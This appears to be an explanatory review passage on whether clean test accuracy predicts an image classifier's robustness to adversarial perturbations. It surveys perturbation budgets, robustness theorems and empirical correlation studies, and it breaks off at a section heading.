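# Whether clean test accuracy shows how reliable a model is when its inputs are manipulated

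## What test accuracy measures and what manipulating an input changes

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a machine-learning model answers correctly. It is the main figure usually reported for a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model's answers stay correct when someone alters the inputs to cause mistakes. A classifier can have nearly perfect clean accuracy and almost no adversarial robustness. A change that a person would not notice can be enough to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

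Developers train a classifier on one set of labelled examples, the training set, then count how many examples it gets right in another, the held-out test set. Much of the evidence about robustness comes from three public image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes).

Most of this evidence comes from neural networks, which classify an input by computing a score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so class k receives p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). If a photograph of a cat produces logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for truck, softmax gives cat 84%, dog 11% and truck 4%. The model answers "cat", and the probability of that answer is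 what *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) calls the model's confidence. The gap of 2 between the two highest logits is the logit margin. An alteration to the picture only has to close that gap to change the answer. For example, if cat falls to 2.9 and dog rises to 3.1, the model answers "dog". Clean accuracy does not measure the margin, so a cat recognised at 84% counts the same as one recognised at 43%.

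### Accuracy as an estimate of an average

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) sets out the standard reasoning for evaluating a model on a test set. Inputs x and their correct labels y come from a distribution D, which nobody can write down. The aim is to estimate P(f(x) ≠ y), the probability that the model f errs on a new draw from D. The test set is a sample from D, so the share of errors on it serves as the estimate.

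A model that classifies 9,800 of 10,000 test images correctly has a clean accuracy of 98%. If the images are independent draws from D, the standard error is √(0.98 × 0.02 / 10,000), or 0.14 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about 0.3 points, in each direction, from 97.7% to 98.3%. The model should misclassify about two in every hundred new images from the same source.

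The confidence interval accounts only for random variation in which images were sampled, so a model's accuracy can fall outside it even on a new test set built to match the original. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet from the same image sources, following the original labelling instructions. The best CIFAR-10 model had scored 98.4% on the original test set, with an interval from 98.1% to 98.6%, but scored 95.5% on the new one. The best ImageNet model fell from 83% to 72%. The researchers attributed the drops to slightly harder images rather than years of tuning on the old test sets, because the ranking of the models hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one. The old scores therefore overestimated accuracy on the new images but were a very good guide to which model would do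 better.

### Why the guarantee lapses when someone chooses the input

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 values, all whole numbers from 0 to 255. Changing every value by up to 8 in either direction leaves the subject of the picture easy to recognise. Each value then has 17 possibilities (fewer near the ends of the range), so the picture has up to 17^3072 versions, a number with 3,780 digits, and the test set contains only one of them.

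Imagine a classifier that goes wrong on exactly one of those versions of every picture it otherwise gets right. Someone who tries versions at random will almost certainly miss it, but someone who knows where it lies can produce a mistake every time. The clean accuracy is 98% in both cases, and it is a correct estimate of the average over D. Real classifiers have far more bad versions than this. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found that they fill broad continuous regions, so an attacker does not have to hit an isolated point.

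The statistical argument holds only if the inputs do not depend on the model. As Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) explain in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, if an attacker follows a procedure that ignores the model, the procedure defines a distribution of inputs, and the defender can collect samples from it to measure accuracy and to train on. If the procedure uses the model's parameters, no fixed distribution exists, because retraining the model changes the inputs. Gilmer and colleagues treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once someone optimises against it.

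Calibration, like test accuracy, is measured as an average over ordinary inputs. Guo and colleagues define a model as calibrated when its confidence matches its success rate, so that of 100 answers given at 80% confidence, 80 are right. Calibration on ordinary inputs doesn't show how often answers given at 80% confidence are right when an attacker has manipulated the inputs.

### Ordinary variation, random noise and chosen changes

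Photographs vary in light, weather, focus and compression. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) tests how well classifiers handle this kind of variation. Its ImageNet-C benchmark applies 15 types of corruption, including snow, motion blur and pixelation, at five levels of severity each. The score is an average over the corruptions, which, like natural variation, are not tailored to the model being tested.

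Random noise is the simplest corruption, and researchers often study it by itself because the mathematics is tractable. Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to every pixel value. Most such noise does surprisingly little harm. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compares it with changes computed to fool a small MNIST network that had a test error of 1.64%. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused an error rate of 5%. The computed changes had an average size of 0.058 and made the network fail on every image. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves a related result for affine classifiers, which add up weighted inputs and compare the sum with a cut-off. To alter such a classifier's decision, random noise must be about √d times as large as the smallest change that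 does so, where d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 picture, √d is about 55.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) describes both random noise and deliberately chosen changes in terms of the error set, the set of all inputs the model gets wrong. A noise test estimates how likely a random sample is to land in the error set. An adversarial test checks whether any part of the error set lies within a given distance of the clean image. Part of the error set can be very close to the clean image yet too thin for random samples to hit.

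An attacker searches for changes to an input that make the model fail. The attacker may have access to the model's internals (a white-box attack) or may only be able to submit inputs and see the answers (a black-box attack). The search can be simple, and the changes can be large. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, describes a study of a commercial detector for phishing web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the investigators found 100 adversarial ones, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images. Blur is also one of the corruptions in ImageNet-C. Blur produced by a camera is ordinary variation, but it counts as manipulation when someone selects it because it makes the model fail. A model's average score on blurred images therefore does not establish how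 well it handles those an attacker has selected.

### Budgets and robust accuracy

If an attacker could change an image without limit, they could replace a cat with a dog, and "dog" would be the right answer. Tests therefore allow only perturbations, which are changes that should leave the correct answer the same. In practice, tests do this by limiting the size of the change, which they measure with a norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value in the image, and the L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest size the test allows.

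The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, which is the 8-step limit used above. The limit applies to each colour value separately, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Changing all 3,072 values by the full 8 steps stays within this budget but gives an L2 distance of about 1.74. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of image models, also runs an L2 test on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.5, which rules out that change but allows a single value to change by 127 steps if the others stay the same.

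Suppose a model correctly labels a photograph of a frog. If any version of the photograph within the budget comes out as "deer", that version is an adversarial example, and the photograph counts as a failure however many other versions come out right. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model answers correctly under every perturbation within the budget. (Gilmer and colleagues prefer a broader definition of adversarial example, any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, since real attackers seldom have to stay close to an original.)

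Testing every altered version of an image is impossible, and calculating robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general, so Croce and colleagues run four attacks one after another and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound, because a better search might find failures that these attacks missed. In their snapshot of the CIFAR-10 ranking, the top model had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.56%. Its developers had used adversarial training, which means training on inputs perturbed to cause errors. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error of the robust figure is about 0.9 percentage points either way, but that interval applies only to the four attacks used, and accuracy under a new attack could fall outside it.

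Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy at a budget of zero, and it can only stay level or fall as the budget grows. Plotting robust accuracy against the budget gives the robustness-perturbation curve. An input stops counting as correct once the budget reaches its minimum perturbation, the size of the smallest change that makes the model's answer wrong. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, sketches two hypothetical classifiers whose curves cross. The one with higher clean accuracy loses accuracy faster as the budget grows, so someone choosing by clean accuracy alone would pick the classifier that does worse under stronger attacks.

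### The discovery of adversarial examples

Security researchers studied manipulated inputs before image researchers did. Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when two teams showed that a few well-chosen edits could get a spam email past a linear filter and leave the message readable. The work extended to deep networks in 2013, when two groups independently used gradients to build manipulated inputs. The gradient of a score shows which way to move every input value at once to change the score fastest.

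Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. The detectors counted about 100 keywords in each file, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove any, since removal might corrupt the file. A linear detector almost always passed a malicious file as legitimate after 5 to 10 additions. The attack worked nearly as well when the attacker had no access to the detector's parameters and trained a substitute on 100 samples. The detectors had classified almost all the unmodified test files correctly, so their test accuracy did not reveal this weakness. The first attacks on neural networks succeeded much less often because the search stalled where the networks' scores were flat. When the researchers steered the search towards files that resembled legitimate ones, it succeeded far more often, which shows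 that an attack can fail because of how it searches rather than because the model is reliable.

Szegedy and colleagues, who gave adversarial examples their name, searched for the smallest change to an image, measured in L2 distance, that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong label while keeping all pixel values in their legal range. For every sample they tried, on every network they studied, they found a misclassified image that was hard to distinguish visually from the original. They made AlexNet, a leading ImageNet model of the time, label a varied set of pictures as ostriches. Many of the altered images also fooled networks the team had trained separately, some on different data, so the failures were not specific to a single training run.

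Goodfellow and colleagues then showed that the attack could take very little computation. Their fast gradient sign method takes a single step, η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ), where J is the model's training loss. This changes every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the loss. They applied it to a logistic regression model, one of the simplest classifiers, that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6%. With ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rose to 99%. That is a large change, but MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, and people can still read the altered ones easily. A neural network on the full ten-digit task misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

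### Implying robustness and predicting it

High clean accuracy does not guarantee high robust accuracy when changes to the inputs are deliberately chosen. A guarantee would have to hold for every accurate model, and the logistic regression model whose error rose from 1.6% to 99% is a counterexample. Whether clean accuracy helps predict reliability under manipulation is a separate question.

Clean accuracy predicts reliability under a given kind of change if models with higher clean accuracy also tend to make fewer errors under that change. Recht and colleagues found a close relationship for new photographs from the same source. That relationship need not hold for manipulated inputs, and the earliest measurements gave some reason to doubt that it does. Szegedy and colleagues reported the average distortion needed to make each of six MNIST classifiers get every image wrong. The least accurate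 classifier, with a test error of 20%, needed the most distortion (0.14), while the network with an error of 1.64% needed the least (0.058). However, six small models, some of which differed mainly in how strongly training penalised large weights, cannot establish a rule in either direction.

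## How a very accurate classifier can have errors close to almost every input

A classifier that adds up many weak clues can label almost every ordinary input correctly and still get almost all of them wrong after a small, deliberately chosen change to each one. Suppose each input has a label of +1 or −1 and is described by 10,000 numbers, called features. Each feature equals 0.03 times the label plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time.

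The classifier averages all 10,000 features and outputs the sign of the average. Every feature contains the same signal, 0.03 times the label, so averaging leaves the signal unchanged. The noise is independent across features and partly cancels, which reduces its standard deviation by a factor of √10,000, from 1 to 0.01. The signal is now three standard deviations from zero. Noise pushes the average to the wrong side only 0.13% of the time, which gives a clean accuracy of about 99.9%.

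If an attacker who knows the label shifts every feature by 0.06 against it, the average moves by the same amount, because the shifts all point the same way and don't cancel. The average goes from 0.03 on the right side of zero to 0.03 on the wrong side, and accuracy drops to about 0.1%. Each feature has moved by only 6% of the standard deviation of its noise.

If a coin toss decides the direction of each shift instead, the shifts mostly cancel, as the noise does. The average typically moves by 0.06/100, or 0.0006, and accuracy stays at about 99.9%. The random and chosen changes differ only in direction, since both have a size of 0.06 in L-infinity and 6 in L2. To move the average by 0.03, an attacker who chooses the directions needs to shift each feature by 0.03, while shifts in random directions would need to be about 3 per feature, or 100 times as large. This is the factor of √d that *Robustness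 of classifiers* derives for affine classifiers.

An attacker with an L-infinity budget of ε can move the average by at most ε, so the robustness-perturbation curve is easy to calculate. Robust accuracy is 97.7% at a budget of 0.01, 84% at 0.02, 50% at 0.03 and 0.1% at 0.06.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

The averaging classifier can use only weak features because its inputs contain no others. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a model with one added feature whose sign small changes cannot flip. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is weak, with mean ηy and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the weak features gives more than 99% accuracy when η is at least 3/√d. The example above is the case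 d = 10,000 and η = 0.03.

When p = 0.95, a classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time, and no budget below 1 can change its answer, because an attacker would have to move that feature from +1 or −1 past zero. A classifier that uses the weak features is more accurate but much easier to fool. Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can have both advantages. By their Theorem 2.1, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most δ·p/(1 − p) against an attacker with an L-infinity budget of at least 2η. Here the limit is 19δ, so a clean accuracy of 96% allows at most 76% robust accuracy, 99% allows at most 19%, and 99.9% allows at most 1.9%.

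In the proof, an attacker leaves the first feature alone and shifts every weak feature by 2η against the label. The weak features then have the distribution they would have if the label were reversed. On clean inputs, the first feature conflicts with the weak ones 5% of the time, when it is wrong. After the attack, they conflict 95% of the time. Conflicting inputs have the same distribution before and after the attack, but after it the correct label is the one the first feature indicates. A classifier therefore gets attacked conflicts wrong at the same rate as it gets clean conflicts right.

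A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes mistakes on 1% of inputs. Clean conflicts make up 5% of inputs, so even if all the mistakes are on clean conflicts, the classifier gets only a fifth of them wrong. It therefore gets only a fifth of the attacked conflicts right, and a fifth of 95% is 19%.

In the general case, let u be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs where the features agree, and v its error rate on those where they conflict. The clean error is pu + (1 − p)v, and the accuracy under this attack is (1 − p)u + pv. If p is at least one half, each term of the accuracy under attack is at most p/(1 − p) times the corresponding term of the clean error, which proves the theorem. The limit is also the best possible, since at δ = 5% it equals 95%, which the first feature achieves by itself.

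The theorem covers every classifier, including the Bayes-optimal classifier, which makes the fewest errors possible given full knowledge of the distribution. More data or a larger model therefore would not help. The result also depends on the attack budget. With the same data and a budget of 0.01 instead of 0.06, the averaging classifier is still correct on 97.7% of inputs under attack, so it is both accurate and robust.

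Tsipras and colleagues also showed which classifier ordinary training would produce. They analysed a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, with η of at least 4/√d and p of at most 0.975. Minimising the ordinary loss gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 2η. Minimising the loss under attack instead produces a classifier that ignores the weak features and has clean and robust accuracy of p.

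They found a similar pattern in real data when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels that were only very weakly related to the label. When they trained on only the most informative pixels and then added weaker ones, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. Szegedy and colleagues had observed that altered images that fool one network often fool another. This may also be because the networks rely on the same weak features, so the same shift makes both fail.

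### Large random noise and small chosen changes

The gap between random and chosen changes doesn't depend on the specific structure of the averaging example. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, derived it from the geometry of inputs with many dimensions. Their simplest theorem concerns a single input near a flat decision boundary, the surface where a classifier's answer changes. If random perturbations are drawn from a ball whose radius is k times the input's distance from the boundary, the probability that a perturbation crosses the boundary is at most ½(1 − 1/k²)^(d/2). For a CIFAR-10 image, which has d = 3,072 dimensions, the bound is less than 10⁻²⁷ when k is 5 and about one in ten million when k is 10.

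To cover whole classes of inputs, Sutton and colleagues assumed that each class lies within a ball of radius 1. The two centres are 2m apart, so the balls overlap when m is less than 1, and the boundary is the flat surface midway between them. The inputs must also be reasonably spread out: nowhere may their density exceed A times that of a uniform distribution over the ball, where A is a constant. Under these conditions:

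- clean accuracy is at least 1 − ½A(1 − m²)^(d/2);
- the share of inputs that some change of L2 length s can push into error is at least 1 − ½A(1 − (s − m)²)^(d/2), for s between m and 1 + m;
- a random perturbation from a ball of radius s causes an error with probability at most A(1 − (m/(1 + s))²)^(d/2).

With uniform classes (A = 1), 10,000 dimensions and m = 0.05, the classifier makes at most two errors per million clean inputs, but a chosen change of length 0.15 can make it fail on practically every input. Random perturbations of that length cause errors less than once in 10,000 tries, and those of length 0.5 cause errors at most 0.4% of the time. Nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to any flat surface through its centre, so almost every input is about m from the boundary and a small chosen change can cross it. Random perturbations of these lengths rarely do, because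 each spreads its length over 10,000 directions, only one of which leads straight to the boundary.

The gap m makes the weakness hard to find by adding random noise to inputs. Sutton and colleagues compared this case with one where two half-balls touch along their flat faces, with the boundary between them. Inputs then lie so close to the boundary that random noise changes a steady share of the answers, however many dimensions there are. With any fixed gap, that share shrinks exponentially as dimensions are added. A classifier can therefore pass a noise test because a small gap separates its inputs from the boundary, even if an attacker can easily move inputs across that gap.

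Their experiments used networks trained to tell apart two classes from CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) or a German traffic-sign dataset, along with two pretrained ImageNet networks. They moved each correctly classified image along the gradient and recorded the shortest change that caused an error. For each image where this attack succeeded, they then tried 2,000 random perturbations up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long as that change. For the two-class networks, the table gives the median result on test images.

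| Images | Clean accuracy | Fooled by the attack | Of those, fooled by any random perturbation: 2× | 5× | 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pairs | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST pairs | 99.4% | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic-sign pairs | 98.5% | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 70.8% | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 66.5% | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

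Random noise several times as large as a successful attack usually did no harm, as the theory predicts. But when the noise was ten times as large, the networks failed far more often than they would with a flat boundary. On CIFAR-10, a flat boundary would give each random try at most a one in ten million chance of causing an error, so 2,000 tries should find an error on at most about 0.02% of images. The measured figure was 40.6%. One likely reason is that the attack searched along a single straight line, so it may have missed shorter changes that cause errors. If the boundary were half as far away as recorded, the noise would be 20 times that distance, and 2,000 tries would almost always find an error. Curved boundaries could also contribute.

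Some of the attacks also exceeded the RobustBench L2 budget of 0.5. The search allowed lengths of up to 5, and the average length of the shortest successful attack ranged from 0.35 to 1.47 across the CIFAR-10 pairs. The results are therefore stronger evidence about the ratio between random and chosen changes than about robust accuracy at a standard budget.

Adding noise during training didn't remove the weakness when Sutton and colleagues tried it on nine CIFAR-10 pairs. With the strongest noise, which could change a pixel value by its whole range, clean accuracy fell by 5 to 21 percentage points. The share of correctly classified images open to attack rose for five pairs and fell for four.

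The assumption that inputs are spread out is questionable. If real photographs fill only a tiny part of the ball that contains them, A must be enormous and the bounds become uninformative. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested the corresponding assumption behind theorems that adversarial examples are inevitable. They found that real image classes occupy a share of the input space that shrinks at least exponentially as resolution rises, so those theorems imply nothing about such classes.

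Attacks nevertheless became easier by their measure. An adversarially trained network that classified vegetable seeds could be fooled on 90% of images by a typical change per colour value of about 6.6 steps out of 255 at 64 × 64 pixels, but only about 1.2 at 400 × 400. The larger images had 39 times as many colour values, so the total L2 length of the change rose slightly. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues left open whether the trend comes from the geometry of the data or from the design of the networks.

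### Whether the right answer stays the same

In the averaging example, a shift of 0.06 against the label makes an input statistically indistinguishable from a genuine input of the other class, so the original label may no longer be correct. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2019) argues that the apparent conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from ignoring this possibility. The usual definition of robustness counts any prediction other than the original label as a failure, even if the change to the input has altered its true class.

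Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, distinguishes three definitions of success and warns that mixing them up produces claims that only seem to contradict each other. They give very different results for the averaging classifier after the shift of 0.06:

| Definition | The answer after the change must match | Share of inputs that pass |
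|---|---|---|
| Corrupted instance | the original label | 0.1% |
| Prediction change | the classifier's own answer before the change | 0.3% |
| Error region | the true class of the changed input | 100% |

The last figure uses the Bayes-optimal answer as the true class of the changed input. The averaging classifier is Bayes-optimal for these data, so it cannot be wrong by that standard.

Suggala and colleagues defined adversarial changes relative to a reference classifier, which for photographs would be human judgement. A change counts as adversarial only if the model was right before it and wrong after it, while the reference gives the same answer both times. Under this definition, if the reference is Bayes-optimal, every classifier that minimises ordinary error plus any chosen multiple of adversarial error is also Bayes-optimal, so robustness does not require giving up accuracy.

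This removes the conflict in the model of Tsipras and colleagues if the reference is the Bayes-optimal classifier. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, that classifier relies mainly on the weak features, so a shift of 2η changes its answer too. If the reference is a person who looks only at the first feature, the shift still counts as an attack and the conflict remains. Suggala and colleagues noted that a trade-off can return when the reference is not Bayes-optimal.

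Which reference is right for photographs is partly an empirical question. Suggala and colleagues start from the common view that people are both accurate and robust, which would mean the two goals are compatible. Tsipras and colleagues replied to that view by noting that models beat people on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. With human judgement as the reference, however, errors within the usual CIFAR-10 budget still count as failures under the new definition, because people still recognise the picture.

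Suggala and colleagues showed that, under the usual definition, the conflict between accuracy and robustness depends on a margin. If some Bayes-optimal rule never changes its answer within distance ε of an input, training against attacks of size ε does not reduce accuracy. If no such rule exists, a strong enough emphasis on robustness does. In their example, the points lay in two squares separated by a gap of 2, and noisy labels made 30% the lowest possible error rate. Training against attacks of size up to 1, half the gap, left the error at 30%, while training against larger attacks could raise it.

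### How far apart real image classes are

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from each image to the nearest one with a different label in four image collections. They used L-infinity distance, the largest difference at any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the smallest distance was 0.212, nearly seven times the usual attack budget (the most an attacker may change any pixel) of 0.031, or 8/255. For MNIST it was 0.737, against a budget of 0.1. For the street-number collection SVHN it was 0.094, against a budget of 0.031, after the removal of three duplicate or very noisy images out of 73,257. The smallest distance in a simplified version of ImageNet also exceeded the budget, apart from a few such images.

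A classifier can be both accurate and robust if the gap between classes is more than twice the attacker's budget. Yang and colleagues proved this with a classifier that chooses the class nearest to the input. Suppose the classes are 0.212 apart and an attacker moves an image by 0.031. The image is then at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from every other, so the classifier's answer stays the same. They concluded that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict in these image tasks. They argue that the data of Tsipras and colleagues are unrepresentative because the two classes overlap, and that the theorem needs a larger budget, relative to the separation between classes, than those in common use.

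The proof requires a gap between the classes across all images that could occur, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. The gap in a sample can be much larger than the gap between the classes. For example, in a sample of 50,000 inputs from the model of Tsipras and colleagues with 10,000 weak features, two inputs with different labels almost always differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, because there are so many noisy features. The sample would easily pass the separation test at a budget of 0.06, even though Theorem 2.1 rules out an accurate and robust classifier for that distribution. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that their measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on the full distribution, but argued that images near another class must at least be rare, since none turned up in the test sets.

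The distance-based classifier also needs every possible image of each class, which no training set contains. Yang and colleagues trained networks for robustness, but the networks still lost some clean accuracy and performed much better on training images than on new ones. Yang and colleagues attributed the shortfall to training methods rather than to the task. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the importance of the amount of training data.

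### The difference between "can coexist" and "must conflict"

Even when an accurate and robust classifier exists, a model trained to high accuracy may not be robust. Suggala and colleagues gave an example in which only a few features carry information and the rest are noise. A classifier that gives each noise feature a tiny weight has an error rate at most two percentage points above the minimum, but an attacker can cause errors on at least 95% of inputs by slightly shifting all the noise features. Those shifts don't change the Bayes-optimal answer, which ignores the noise features, so they count as attacks even under the stricter definition.

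In another of their examples, the extra features are always zero in the data, so the weights on them have no effect until someone changes the features. Robust and non-robust classifiers can therefore both reach the best possible clean accuracy, and a clean test cannot tell them apart. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, leaves the random initial weights on these features unchanged. With high probability, it produces a classifier with optimal clean accuracy and an adversarial error of at least 95%.

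The newest results concern how much accuracy a classifier must give up to be as robust as possible. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) allowed classifiers of any shape and compared the decision boundary of the Bayes-optimal classifier with that of the classifier that makes the fewest errors under attack. If the two classes have smoothly varying densities that cross cleanly at a single optimal boundary, then within any bounded region the two boundaries are at most a constant times √ε apart, or a constant times ε if the optimal boundary is smoother. Morris and colleagues contrast this with earlier results for simple families of classifiers, including Nakkiran's argument that robustness conflicts with simplicity rather than with accuracy. They place the example of Tsipras and colleagues in that group, but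 Theorem 2.1 of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, so greater flexibility would not avoid its limit.

The bound offers limited reassurance for images. It keeps the boundary close to the most accurate one but doesn't guarantee that many inputs lie far enough from that boundary to stay correctly classified under attack. The constant can also grow with the number of dimensions. For finite training sets, the number of examples the guarantee requires grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^(1.5d). For CIFAR-10 images at the usual budget, that comes to a number with more than 6,000 digits. Fewer examples might be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't show this.

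These results are compatible because they concern different data and different limits on how much an attacker can change an input. Accuracy and robustness must conflict when the attacker can change the most informative features enough to make one class look like another, because the remaining features are reliable but predict the class less accurately. They need not conflict when the classes are more than twice the attacker's limit apart. Distances between sampled photographs are not enough to determine which case applies to photographs in general.

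## Whether more accurate image models are also more robust

Among image classifiers trained in similar ways, the more accurate ones are usually more robust, but the pattern can reverse when training methods differ. A model trained only on unmodified images may be the most accurate in a group and still fail on every image under attack. Researchers who measured clean accuracy and robustness in many existing models initially got contradictory results.

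The Pearson and Kendall rank correlations both run from −1 to 1. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the results follow a straight line. The Kendall rank correlation is the share of model pairs in which the more accurate model is also more robust, minus the share in which it is less robust. A Kendall value of 0.6 therefore means that the more accurate model is also more robust in 80% of pairs.

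### Four comparisons with different answers

*Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2016) found that more accurate networks were harder to fool. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2017) found a strong correlation between accuracy and robustness, with large exceptions. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that the more accurate ones tended to be easier to fool. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) tested every distinct design in a public catalogue and found that the rank correlation between accuracy and robustness varied with the attack and with how much it was allowed to change the image.

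| Study | Models | Attack | Budget | Higher clean accuracy went with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rozsa and colleagues | 8 standard models, ImageNet | one direction per image, three variants | none; size of the change that worked | more robustness |
| Cubuk and colleagues | 9,360 adversarially trained models, CIFAR-10 | one step | 8/255 | more robustness, but a 22-point spread above 85% clean accuracy |
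| Su and colleagues | 18 standard models, ImageNet | many steps towards a chosen wrong label | none; size of the smallest change found | less robustness |
| Jung and colleagues | 6,466 standard designs, CIFAR-10 and two other collections | four attacks | 0.1/255 to 8/255 | different results for different attacks and budgets |

Rozsa and colleagues tested eight networks on 10,000 images that all of them classified correctly. For each image, they calculated a direction from the gradient and moved the image along it until the network's label changed. Fooling the more accurate networks generally took larger changes. For example, in one photograph of a tiger shark, a change of 1 step out of 255 fooled VGG-16 (68% accurate on ImageNet), while ResNet-152 (75% accurate) needed a change of 9 steps. They did not calculate a correlation coefficient for this trend.

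Cubuk and colleagues studied networks from an automated search for designs that resist attack. They trained each network for only ten passes through 25,000 images, with half of every batch altered by a one-step attack, and then measured its accuracy under the fast gradient sign method. Among networks with more than 85% clean accuracy, accuracy under attack spanned 22 percentage points but had a standard deviation of only 2.6. Most of these networks were therefore close to the average, and the search made use of the few that were far from it. After full training, its best design was more robust than a design chosen for clean accuracy alone, though both had 95.1% clean accuracy.

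Su and colleagues tested models with clean accuracies from 41.5% to 82.7%. They reported that the size of the smallest successful change fell in proportion to the logarithm of the error rate:

L-infinity size = 0.029 × ln(1 − accuracy) + 0.062,

on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The formula gives 0.038 for AlexNet, which was 56.9% accurate, and 0.011 for NASNet, which was 82.7% accurate. However, the researchers fitted it to only six of the 18 models, those on the Pareto frontier. A model is on this frontier if no other model is both more accurate and more robust. Any line through such models has to slope downwards, because a model that another one beats on both measures is excluded. The formula therefore describes the best available compromises and cannot establish that accuracy lowers robustness in general. One of the excluded models, a small MobileNet with 59.1% accuracy, was among the easiest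 to fool.

Jung and colleagues tested NAS-Bench-201, a catalogue of 6,466 distinct network designs, all trained the same way on unmodified images. Besides the fast gradient sign method, they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and brings the image back within the budget after each one. They also used APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and Square Attack, a random search that needs only the model's outputs. Among 408 designs with the same number of parameters, average accuracy over all attacks and budgets ranged from 21% to 40%.

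They also ran automated searches that picked a design by either its clean accuracy or its accuracy under the one-step attack. The table shows how the chosen designs did on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual one. Results are averaged over 100 runs of the most successful search method. The last column gives the highest score of any design in the catalogue, which may be a different design in each row.

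| Attack | Chosen by clean accuracy | Chosen by one-step accuracy | Best in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 93.9% | 94.7% |
| Fast gradient sign | 64.0% | 69.1% | 69.2% |
| PGD | 41.2% | 48.3% | 58.9% |
| APGD | 18.7% | 23.2% | 54.0% |
| Square Attack | 69.6% | 69.5% | 73.6% |

Against Square Attack, choosing a design by clean accuracy worked about as well as choosing by one-step accuracy, and came within 4 points of the best possible result. Against APGD, choosing by clean accuracy fell 35 points short of the best, and choosing by one-step accuracy was not much better. Choosing the design most resistant to APGD would recover those 35 points, but that design may be considerably less accurate on clean images.

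### Weak attacks and extreme budgets

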